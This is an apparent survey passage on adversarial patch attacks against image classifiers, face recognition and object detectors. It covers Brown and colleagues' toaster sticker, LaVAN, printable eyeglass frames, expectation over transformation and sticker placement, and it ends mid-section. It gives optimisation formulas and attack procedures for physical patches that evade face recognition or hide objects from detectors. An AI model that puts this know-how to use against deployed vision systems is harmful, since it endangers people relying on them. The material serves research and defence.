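# Adversarial patches and localised adversarial noise: from the printed sticker to physical attacks on object detectors

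## What a patch attack is and how it is tested

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker computes to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output. It covers one region of an image or one physical surface, and can be a square of pixels in an image file, a sticker on a tabletop, a printed shirt or the paint on a car. Patches are a type of adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that are designed to make a model err but look valid to a person.

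Early work on adversarial examples mostly dealt with changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible patch instead. They reasoned that many systems process images without anyone checking each one, and that a person who does notice the sticker may take it for art. A visible pattern is also much more likely to still work after being printed and photographed, and anyone can download the file and print it.

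### How an attacker uses gradients

An image classifier maps an image to one label from a fixed list. The image reaches the network as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Layer by layer, the network turns the array $x$ into one score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{z_k}}$$

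The class with the highest probability is the output. Some systems also require that probability to pass a threshold before they report anything.

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers the loss is usually the cross-entropy $J(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is close to zero when the true class $y$ has nearly all the probability and grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and training repeatedly shifts the weights a little against this gradient. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J$. For each pixel value, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise.

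The simplest use of this gradient is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attack changes every value in the image by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss for that target class.

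Tiny changes to each input can add up to a large effect because there are so many inputs. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction changes the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in which shifting each input by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%. Real networks are not linear, and Guesmi and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

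### Replacing a region instead of adding noise

The usual attack keeps the change to an image faint by limiting its norm. If $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original, the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts the altered pixels. A typical rule caps the $L_\infty$ norm at 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly.

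A patch attack reverses the bargain: the attacker may touch only a few pixels, and may do anything to them. *LaVAN* (2018), whose title is short for localised and visible adversarial noise, builds the altered image this way, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defences, writes the construction as

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\delta$ now stands for the pixel values of the patch. The mask $m$ is an array of the same size as the image that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two arrays (the Hadamard product). The formula therefore replaces every pixel inside the patch completely and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker runs gradient steps on $\delta$ alone. In LaVAN's experiments the mask was typically a square of 42 by 42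 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area.

Some localised attacks add noise to the image instead of replacing part of it. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses $x+(N\odot M)$, where $M$ is again a mask and $N$ is noise, so the original content shows through and the aim is still to escape notice. The replacement formula looks similar but describes a different threat. It fits a sticker on a real object because the sticker covers what is beneath it.

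A patch can be made for one image, or it can be universal, meaning that the same pattern works on many images and in many positions without new computation. Universality matters most in physical attacks, because the attacker cannot know the exact frame the camera will record.

### What changes with an object detector

A classifier outputs one label for the whole image, whereas an object detector outputs a list of boxes, ideally one for each object in view. Each box has a position, a class label and a confidence score.

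In the standard designs, the network first covers the image densely with candidate boxes of several sizes and shapes, far more than there are objects. For each candidate it computes a correction to the position and size, a score for each class and, in many designs, an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. One-stage detectors, of which the YOLO family is the best known, compute all of this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first use objectness to select a shortlist of regions, then classify each one and refine its box.

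A detector usually produces several overlapping candidate boxes for one pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process with the next most confident box that remains. The detector also discards boxes whose confidence is below a set threshold.

Because a detector produces many candidate boxes for each object, hiding an object is harder than the classifier case would suggest. If a patch weakens only the best box on a pedestrian, that box no longer suppresses the second-best one, which takes its place. The attacker therefore has to push every box that covers the pedestrian below the confidence threshold. Making a pedestrian appear on an empty road takes only one box above the threshold. Objectness is an obvious target for hiding attacks, because in a detector that multiplies objectness into the confidence,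 a low value gives a box low confidence whatever its class scores are.

Researchers measure detectors by precision and recall. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough, commonly when their shared area is at least half of the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that get a correct box. A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

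Average precision (AP) was designed for comparing detectors and is a poor measure of security. A patch can lower AP by hiding objects or by filling the image with false boxes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these effects. AP also summarises performance across many confidence thresholds, while a detector in use runs at one fixed threshold. A large fall in AP therefore doesn't show whether a car's camera still reports the pedestrian in front of it.

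### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can use either a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack computes the patch on a surrogate model that the attacker does have, in the hope that the target makes the same mistake. A query attack submits many versions of the patch to the target and uses the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only labels, to improve the next version. The defence paper *PatchCleanser* (2021) classes both Brown and colleagues' method and LaVAN as white-box, and PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning, as black-box.

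The labels vary between papers. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, classes transfer attacks as black-box, while Guesmi and colleagues call them grey-box. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires checking what the attacker had access to.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular label, which is generally harder. Attacks on detectors have three aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, and a misclassification attack leaves the box in place but changes its label. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* calls the first two vanishing and fabrication attacks.

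The common measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials. The result depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a car films a stop sign for 100 frames on its approach and a patch hides the sign in 80 of them. The attack succeeded in 80% of frames, but if the whole approach counts as one trial, it may have failed, because detecting the sign in the other 20 frames could be enough for the car to brake. If a detector misses a distant sign even without a patch, that miss should not count as a success for the attack.

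### What printing and filming do to a pattern

A physical patch is printed and then captured by a camera before it reaches the model, and both steps alter the pattern. Printers cannot make every colour a screen can, and they shift the colours they do make. From far enough away, several pixels of the pattern fall on one pixel of the sensor. The viewing angle distorts the pattern's shape, and lighting changes its brightness and tint. The camera adds blur and noise, and compression discards fine detail.

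Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of an ordinary faint attack survives being printed and photographed. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and fed them to Inception v3, a standard classifier. Each condition in the main comparison used 102 randomly chosen images. With the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon=16$, printing and photographing barely weakened the attack. The classifier was right on 36.3% of the altered image files and 36.4% of their photographs, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered images.

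Kurakin and colleagues also tested a more refined attack, which takes repeated small steps towards whichever class the network rated least likely. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the image files, but only to 60.0% on the photographs. They defined a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after the transformation. This was 12.5% for the crude attack and 72.2% for the refined one. Their explanation is that repeated steps exploit exact relations between pixel values, and a photograph does not preserve those. Separate tests with synthetic distortions were consistent with this. Changes of brightness and contrast did little harm to the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the refined ones.

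The conditions favoured the attacker. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and software used QR codes in the corners to straighten each photograph before classification, which removed most of the effect of angle and distance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same design with six images and 113 photographs from a newer phone. Printing destroyed the purely digital perturbations, and the classifier labelled the images correctly again. Attacks that included the printer and camera in the optimisation, by computing their loss from the physical-world predictions, did much better and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero. Six images is a small sample, and naive attacks lost more of their effect in this experiment than in the earlier one, but refined digital attacks were fragile on paper in both.

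### Eyeglass frames: smoothness and printable colours

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues came close to the modern patch in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), which attacked face recognition. They first made faint changes to the whole face. This worked every time in digital tests, with a mean change of 1.7 per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the mean error was 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the size of the perturbation itself. So they confined the pattern to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change by any amount.

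They added two penalties to the loss. Total variation punishes differences between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern $r$ with pixels $r_{i,j}$,

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The sum is small when colours change gradually. Keeping it small stops the optimisation from producing speckle that cameras cannot resolve, and smooth patches also look more natural on a pair of glasses.

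The non-printability score punishes colours outside the printer's range. With $P$ as the set of colours that the printer can produce, a pixel of colour $\hat p$ scores

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. Because the distances are multiplied together, a close match with any one printable colour brings the product near zero. To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. They also mapped how the printer shifted each colour and corrected for it before printing.

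The whole problem was then to find the pattern that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X}\text{loss}(x+r,\,c_t)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, $c_t$ is the person to impersonate, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each penalty. The sum over photographs stops the pattern from depending on one expression or pose. At every step the optimiser also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, since glasses slip.

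Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair, against two networks, one that could recognise ten people and one that could recognise 143. They avoided being recognised as themselves in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames to do so against the smaller network. Impersonation was less consistent, with four of six attempts succeeding in more than 87% of photographs and the other two in about 16%. When the system required a minimum confidence, one researcher's success rate at passing as the actress Milla Jovovich fell from 87.87% to 48.48%. All the photographs were taken in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance and with neutral expressions, and the researchers had full access to the networks.

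### The turtle and expectation over transformation

Small random shifts of a pair of glasses are a special case of a general method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of things that might happen to the pattern on its way to the model, and optimises the average result:

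$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is one transformation drawn from $T$, $y_t$ is the target class, $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. In practice, each step applies a batch of random transformations to the current pattern, computes the gradient of the batch average by backpropagating through the transformations, and updates the pattern. EOT prevents solutions that work from only one angle, because they score very low on this objective.

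For a solid object, the transformation renders a colour pattern as a picture of the object in some pose and light. Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, halved or doubled the brightness, and scaled each colour channel by between 0.7 and 1.3. They needed the colour scaling because their 3D printer's colours varied from print to print, so no fixed correction would have helped. They then printed a turtle whose shell carried a pattern aimed at the class "rifle" and took 100 photographs while walking round it. The classifier labelled 82% of the photographs as a rifle, 16% as another wrong class and 2% as a turtle. For a baseball with a pattern aimed at "espresso", it chose espresso 59% of the time, another wrong class 31% of the time and baseball 10% of the time. It labelled the same objects correctly every time when they were printed without the pattern.

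EOT does not guarantee that a pattern will work under changes outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues found that the more kinds of change a pattern must withstand, the larger the alteration it generally needs. An alternative is to photograph the real object many times and optimise over the photographs, as the researchers who put stickers on stop signs did, but this takes additional work for every new object. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that many methods simulate changes in scale, rotation and brightness, although the separate effect of each on robustness is often unknown.

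The turtle's pattern covered the whole object and had to stay close to its natural colours. Brown and colleagues kept the averaging and removed that constraint:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ transforms the patch $p$ by $t$ (for example, a rotation or a change of scale) and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. The target class is $\hat y$. Because the average now also runs over images and locations, the result is a universal patch. Attacks on detectors can use the same structure with a different loss, such as the highest objectness score on any person in the image.

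### The kinds of evidence

Digital experiments paste a patch into stored images. They can be run on thousands of images, but they leave out the effects of the printer and the camera. Filmed trials include both, but usually cover only a handful of objects in one or two places. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 1,000 frames are far from 1,000 independent trials. Rendered scenes let researchers repeat the same approach from every angle and in any weather, but the results are only as good as the renderer. Tests on commercial products include the rest of the system around the model, but usually without access to the model's parameters. Studies of defences report how much accuracy survives under attack, which means little unless the attack was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Proofs give the strongest guarantees, but only under their assumptions. Certified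 robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the output is provably correct against every patch of a stated size, and the proof does not cover larger patches.

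## Digital experiments on image classifiers: the toaster sticker and LaVAN

Digital research on patches against image classifiers starts from two papers. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that anyone could print and place in front of a camera. In *LaVAN*, Danny Karmon, Daniel Zoran and Yoav Goldberg wanted to find out how little of an image an attacker needs to control, and they did not attempt a physical attack. Both groups used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and tried to make the classifier give a specific wrong label that they had chosen.

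### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as their target class and optimised the patch by expectation over transformation. At each training step they pasted it into a random ImageNet photograph at a random position, size and angle, and adjusted its pixels to raise the log-probability of "toaster".

"Adversarial Patch" used five standard ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. The white-box ensemble attack trained one patch on all five and averaged its success across them. The single-model attack trained and tested a patch on one network. The black-box attack trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was a photograph of a real toaster, pasted into the image in place of the patch.

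Brown and colleagues compared their computed patches with an ordinary picture of a toaster. This control matters because "toaster" is a defensible label for any image that contains a toaster. ImageNet counts only one label per image as correct, even when the photograph shows several things, so the ordinary picture might have been enough to make a classifier answer "toaster". It did poorly, and the computed patches were far more effective.

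They tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patch at a random position in each. At that sample size, a success rate near 90% has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points, which is small enough to show how success grows with patch size. *LaVAN* summarises the results as showing that, in the white-box tests, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time.

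The black-box test is harder to interpret. VGG16 and VGG19 differ mainly in depth, so holding out one while training on the other would be a mild test of transfer. Training on several networks also seems essential. *PatchAttack* (2020) reports an experiment that applied Brown and colleagues' method to VGG19 alone, with patches covering 8.95% of the image. VGG19 assigned the target class to 98.20% of 1,000 test images. With the same patches, four other networks assigned it to between 0% and 1.70% of the images and still classified 56.0% to 65.3% correctly.

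Brown and colleagues also tried to disguise the patch as decoration. They describe a method that limits how far any pixel may differ from a starting picture, $\|p-p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty<\epsilon$, but in the experiment they minimised the $L_2$ distance to a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch to the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect but had to cover about 35% of the image to achieve a success rate similar to that of the plain patch at 10%.

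For the physical demonstration, the researchers printed the ensemble patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was added to the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch. The test used only one tabletop scene, so it cannot give a success rate. The researchers advised readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

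Brown and colleagues also pointed Demitasse, a phone app for image recognition, at the printed patch, which had some effect but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggested that the patch might have done better with a penalty for unprintable colours, like the one Sharif and colleagues used for their eyeglass frames. Their introduction says that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the type of classifier, but the result with the app supports a much weaker claim.

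### LaVAN's algorithm

*LaVAN* begins with the easiest case for the attacker: one image, one fixed position and full access to one network, Inception v3. The researchers looked for noise that widens the gap between two of the network's scores:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big[z_{\text{target}}(x')-z_{\text{source}}(x')\big]$$

Here $x'$ is again the image with the noise $\delta$ in place of the masked region, and the source class is the network's answer for the unaltered image. Raising the first term pulls the prediction towards the target class, and lowering the second pushes it away from the original answer. Both terms are logits, and the researchers found that working with these instead of probabilities sped up convergence. One reason may be that the derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is

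$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t}=p_t(1-p_t)$$

which is almost zero when the target class starts out with almost no probability. An attacker who maximised $p_t$ directly would therefore begin with hardly any gradient to follow.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Classify the original image and record the winning class as the source.
2. Set the noise $\delta$ to zero and paste it into the masked region.
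3. Run the altered image through the network and read off the logit of the target class and the logit of the highest-scoring class.
4. Backpropagate from both logits to the pixels, and move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that raises the first and lowers the second.
5. For noise that must be a valid image, clip every value of $\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Paste the noise in again and return to step 3, until the target class reaches the chosen probability.

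Step 4 of the printed pseudocode has the wrong sign. It subtracts the difference between the two gradients, which would lower the target's score, while the objective above requires adding it. Step 3 also needs interpretation, because the two gradients are identical and cancel once the target class has the highest score. A working version has to use the source class or the highest-scoring class other than the target.

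LaVAN uses two kinds of noise, image-domain and network-domain. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these to between 0 and 1 before they reach the network. Image-domain noise stays within that range, so an attacker could save it in an ordinary image. Network-domain noise may take any value, which the LaVAN paper compares to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No camera or image file can deliver values outside the range, so an attacker would have to write them straight into the network's input array. The network-domain results therefore provide information about the network but do not describe a practical attack.

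### How well LaVAN's noise worked

In the single-image tests, the noise was a square covering about 2% of the image. The researchers placed it near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object, and allowed up to 10,000 steps. They counted an attempt as a success when the network chose the target class with at least 90% confidence.

LaVAN reports that network-domain noise succeeded in 79% of 110 configurations. Elsewhere it gives 75 successes in 100 configurations, which is a similar rate. The rate rose to 91% when the target class only had to come first, at any confidence, and to 98% when any wrong label counted.

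This noise was extremely fragile. When the researchers shifted it by one pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. The noise also failed on other images unless they moved a border of the original photograph along with it. The optimisation had evidently fitted the noise to the pixels around it. These results can't be directly reproduced with a physical sticker, because nobody can place one to within a pixel.

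To make noise that works on other images and in other positions, the researchers kept the same method but picked a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. Brown and colleagues had done much the same, but had also varied the size and angle. The researchers stopped when the target class had reached 90% probability in 30 consecutive steps. They made patterns for 14 target classes and tested each on 100 new images, always in the bottom right corner.

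Network-domain noise made the target class the top prediction in 89% of these tests, and did so with at least 90% confidence in 43%. It displaced the original label in every test. Image-domain noise, which better indicates what an attacker could do, made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of tests, reached at least 90% confidence in 28.3%, and displaced the original label in 78.9%. If a system ignores predictions below 90% confidence, the image-domain attack would therefore produce the target label in just over a quarter of cases.

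Even the transferable noise worked better in some positions than in others. The researchers moved the network-domain patterns across each test image in steps of two pixels, and on average the target class reached a confidence of 0.9 at 83% of positions. That is nearly twice the rate in the bottom right corner, so the corner may have been an unusually poor position for the noise, but the paper does not explain the gap.

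The averages also obscure large differences between target classes. *LaVAN* tabulates each target's average score for each source class, using image-domain noise. On photographs of bananas, the baseball pattern gave "baseball" an average score of 0.98, while the volcano pattern gave "volcano" only 0.06. On book jackets the scores were 0.99 and 0.08. The source class also mattered. On photographs of hatchets, even the baseball pattern reached only 0.50, and nearly all the others scored close to zero. With only 14 targets to go on, the researchers guess that a baseball is recognisable from local detail that fits in a small square, such as its stitching, whereas a volcano is recognisable by its overall shape.

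### Why 2% and 10% are not rival results

| | Brown and colleagues | *LaVAN* |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A sticker that works in any scene | A study of how small a region, away from the main object, can change the label |
| Size | Many sizes; about 10% of the image for about 90% success, or about 35% when disguised | One size, about 2% of the image |
| Printing | Printed and photographed | No printing; network-domain values cannot be printed |
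| Access | White-box on five networks; black-box on a held-out network and a phone app | White-box on Inception v3 |
| Universality | Many images, positions, sizes and angles | Either one image and one position, or many images and positions at a fixed size and angle |

The table's figures come from different tests, so they don't show that LaVAN's method is five times as efficient. Brown and colleagues' patch had to work when rotated and resized, and their ensemble patch had to fool five networks with a single pattern. LaVAN's noise was always upright and at full size, and was tested only on the network it was computed for. The success rates also differ. The 10% figure corresponds to success in about 90% of tests, while LaVAN's universal image-domain noise made the target the top prediction in 74.1%.

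A sticker in a real scene also needs to be larger than the minimum that works, because its share of the picture falls with the square of the camera's distance. One that fills 10% of the frame at one metre fills 2.5% at two metres. An attacker with an easier task can use a much smaller area. Brown and colleagues cite a white-box attack that alters one pixel in a 32-by-32 image, about 0.1% of it, and produces some wrong label for most images. A proper comparison of methods would fix the network, the transformations and the definition of success, and vary the size.

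*LaVAN* also disputes Brown and colleagues' explanation that a patch works by being more salient to the network than the real objects in the scene.

### Moving an ordinary sticker

Both papers optimise the pattern and let its position vary at random. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) instead took real stickers, of the kind people put on their faces for fun, and searched only for the position and angle that would make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. In the replacement formula, this means keeping the pattern $\delta$ fixed and moving the mask $m$. The attacker doesn't need to print anything, so the attack avoids the colour errors that weaken printed patterns.

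The attack was black-box and used the target's confidence scores. The search first queried the network on 120 random placements, which could not cover the eyes or mouth. It then combined the better placements, tried positions next to them, and repeated this for up to 30 rounds. Trying neighbouring positions makes sense because the researchers found that successful placements cluster. They tested every allowed position on 1,000 faces from each of two public collections, and found clusters on more than 96% of the faces where the sticker could fool the network at all.

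With the best of three stickers, the search fooled the network FaceNet on 76.26% of faces in one collection, using 478 queries on average. Exhaustive search over positions and angles succeeded on only slightly more faces, 79.52%, but needed 11,640 queries. For the remaining faces, about a fifth of the collection, no placement of that sticker worked. Impersonating a particular person was harder, with a success rate of at most 51.11%, even though the target was always the person the network already ranked second.

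Wei and colleagues also compared their stickers with printed hats and eyeglasses from earlier attacks, which fooled FaceNet 28.85% and 21.21% of the time. The comparison favours the stickers, because the hats and glasses came from white-box attacks on other models and had to transfer without feedback, while the sticker search could query the target hundreds of times for each face.

The placements also worked well on real faces. Nine people wore the stickers while turning their heads, and FaceNet misidentified them in 92.94% to 98.46% of video frames. When the search did not account for how a sticker bends over a cheek, the rate fell to between 48.25% and 59.78%. The same method reached 46.17% on a commercial face-recognition service. On digital images of traffic signs, it fooled a YOLO detector in 83.5% of cases.

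*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) builds on the observation about clusters. Its method learns a probability distribution over positions and angles instead of looking for one best placement, so it can describe whole regions where a fixed pattern is dangerous. These attacks are not universal, because the sticker's position has to suit a particular face or object. The toaster patch, by contrast, works on scenes its makers never saw.

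### Old patches on newer classifiers

Computing a patch for every new network is slow, so researchers often reuse existing ones. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published a standard set of ten for this purpose, *ImageNet-Patch*. Each patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image (about 5% of the area) and is aimed at a different class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They computed each patch jointly on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 test images and tested them on 127 networks. The table shows some of their results.

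| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to compute the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 (used to compute the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| AlexNet (used to compute the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
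| ResNet-50 trained to resist faint attacks | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Best of three networks trained on much more data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

On networks other than the original three, the patches still caused many errors but seldom the intended one. Some of the lost accuracy comes from covering part of the picture, as any opaque square would. Targeted success is a better measure of the patch's own effect, because a blank square is unlikely to make a network classify an image as an electric guitar. Even when the attack failed, the target sometimes ranked highly. GoogLeNet ranked it first in only 9.0% of cases but among its top five answers in 32.6%.

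Placement changes the results for these patches too. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, slid them across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels. The "plate" patch made ResNet-50 give a wrong label in 39% of cases when placed at random, and in 46% when placed on the main object, which a separate segmentation network located. For 84% of images, at least one position worked. When the patch was shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, this fell to 69%. A patch of that size covers 0.2% of the image, not the 2% stated in the paper.

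These measures of success are generous because any wrong label counts and, for the 84% and 69% figures, the attacker could try thousands of positions on each image. There is also no comparison with a plain square in the same places, so the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of hiding the object.

A patch's effect also depends somewhat on the rule that turns a network's features into a label. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) used a toaster patch made for ResNet-50, which cut that network's accuracy from 76.13% to 55.04%. They then replaced its last layer with a vote among the 20 training images whose features were most similar to the input's. Accuracy under the same patch was 59.30%, although the vote was slightly less accurate on clean images. The patch was not designed to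 fool the vote, and one that was might remove this advantage.

Earlier classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. More recent tests include vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of squares and let each square exchange information with all the others. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests the ImageNet-Patch patterns, unchanged, on ten classifiers. Two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, resisted them much better than the convolutional networks did. Adding random noise to the images made the patches more effective across the networks, so tests on clean images may understate the danger.

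The patches came from convolutional networks, and patches transfer poorly even between similar networks, so these results don't show that transformers are safe. In *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), a patch computed on ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy to 0.69%, while the smaller ResNet-18 kept 62.99% of a normal 70.14%. Faint noise over the whole image, also computed on ResNet-50, transferred much better and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.19%.

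Patches computed for a transformer do work on it. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), the attack's success rate against Swin-B/16 rose from 59.5% to 96.8% and then 99.6% as the patch grew, but the patches transferred poorly between models. Researchers still use the two original attacks as tests. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, tests both Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN's, at 40 to 50 pixels a side, against ViT-B/16 and the newer DINOv2.

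Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report attack success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four transformers that they had retrained to decide whether an image shows a person. They optimised patches for the individual transformers, so the transfer from convolutional networks that they describe is of the method, not the patches. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image and could hide much of a person by themselves. The success rate also counts every missed person, including those the network would have missed without a patch. Such misses could make up a large share of the successes against the transformer based on DINOv3, which recognised only 68.58% of the people in the initial test without patches.

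## Why a small region can decide the whole output

Brown and colleagues attributed the success of their toaster sticker to the rule that only one label per photograph counts as correct. The rule forces a network to learn which item is most salient, and they believed that a patch works because it is "much more salient" to the network than any real object. They predicted that an object detector would report the toaster and leave its other detections unchanged, because it does not have to choose one item.

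"Adversarial Patch" neither defines nor measures salience. Salience cannot simply mean resemblance to the target class, because the paper's picture of a real toaster did poorly as a patch.

### LaVAN's gradient test

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg tested whether the patch is the most salient thing in the image. They started with an image that the network misclassified because of the noise, and took small gradient steps over the whole image to raise the score of the original class until the network gave the original label again. Then they added up the absolute changes at each pixel. If the patch were the most salient thing, one would expect most of the change to fall on it. In a second version, they moved the image away from the target class instead.

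The results varied by image. For a whale that the network classified as a baseball, much of the repair altered the noise, but much also altered the whale's body. For a sports car that the network classified as an iPod with 98% confidence, the repair strengthened the front of the car and left the noise almost untouched.

To measure this, they placed 28 noise patterns in the bottom right corner of 100 test images, which gave 2,800 repairs in each direction. For each repair, they found the most active 42 by 42 pixel window, the same size as the noise, and checked whether it overlapped the noise at all. They measured a window's activity either by its largest single change or by the sum of its changes.

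| Noise | Direction of repair | Overlap, by largest change | Overlap, by sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-domain | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Network-domain | Away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Image-domain | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Image-domain | Away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner between 2% and 3% of the time. Six of the eight figures are therefore below chance, and the two highest are about twice chance. Even the low figures are hard to interpret without the same measurement on clean images, because the main object is usually near the centre and the gradient in a corner may be small anyway.

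*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes Brown and colleagues' claim as "invalidated". That is too strong, because a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, not how much a region contributes to the current output. Suppose a score is $x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=100$ and $x_2=1$. The first input contributes 99% of the score, yet both inputs have a gradient of 1.

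A simpler problem with the test is that the network classified these images correctly before the researchers added the noise, so the noise caused the error in the ordinary sense. The gradient steps find an efficient way to change the answer, which may be to strengthen the whale and leave the baseball pattern alone. LaVAN's result still matters for defences that use gradient maps to find patches, because the map may highlight a different part of the image.

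### Large feature values in convolutional networks

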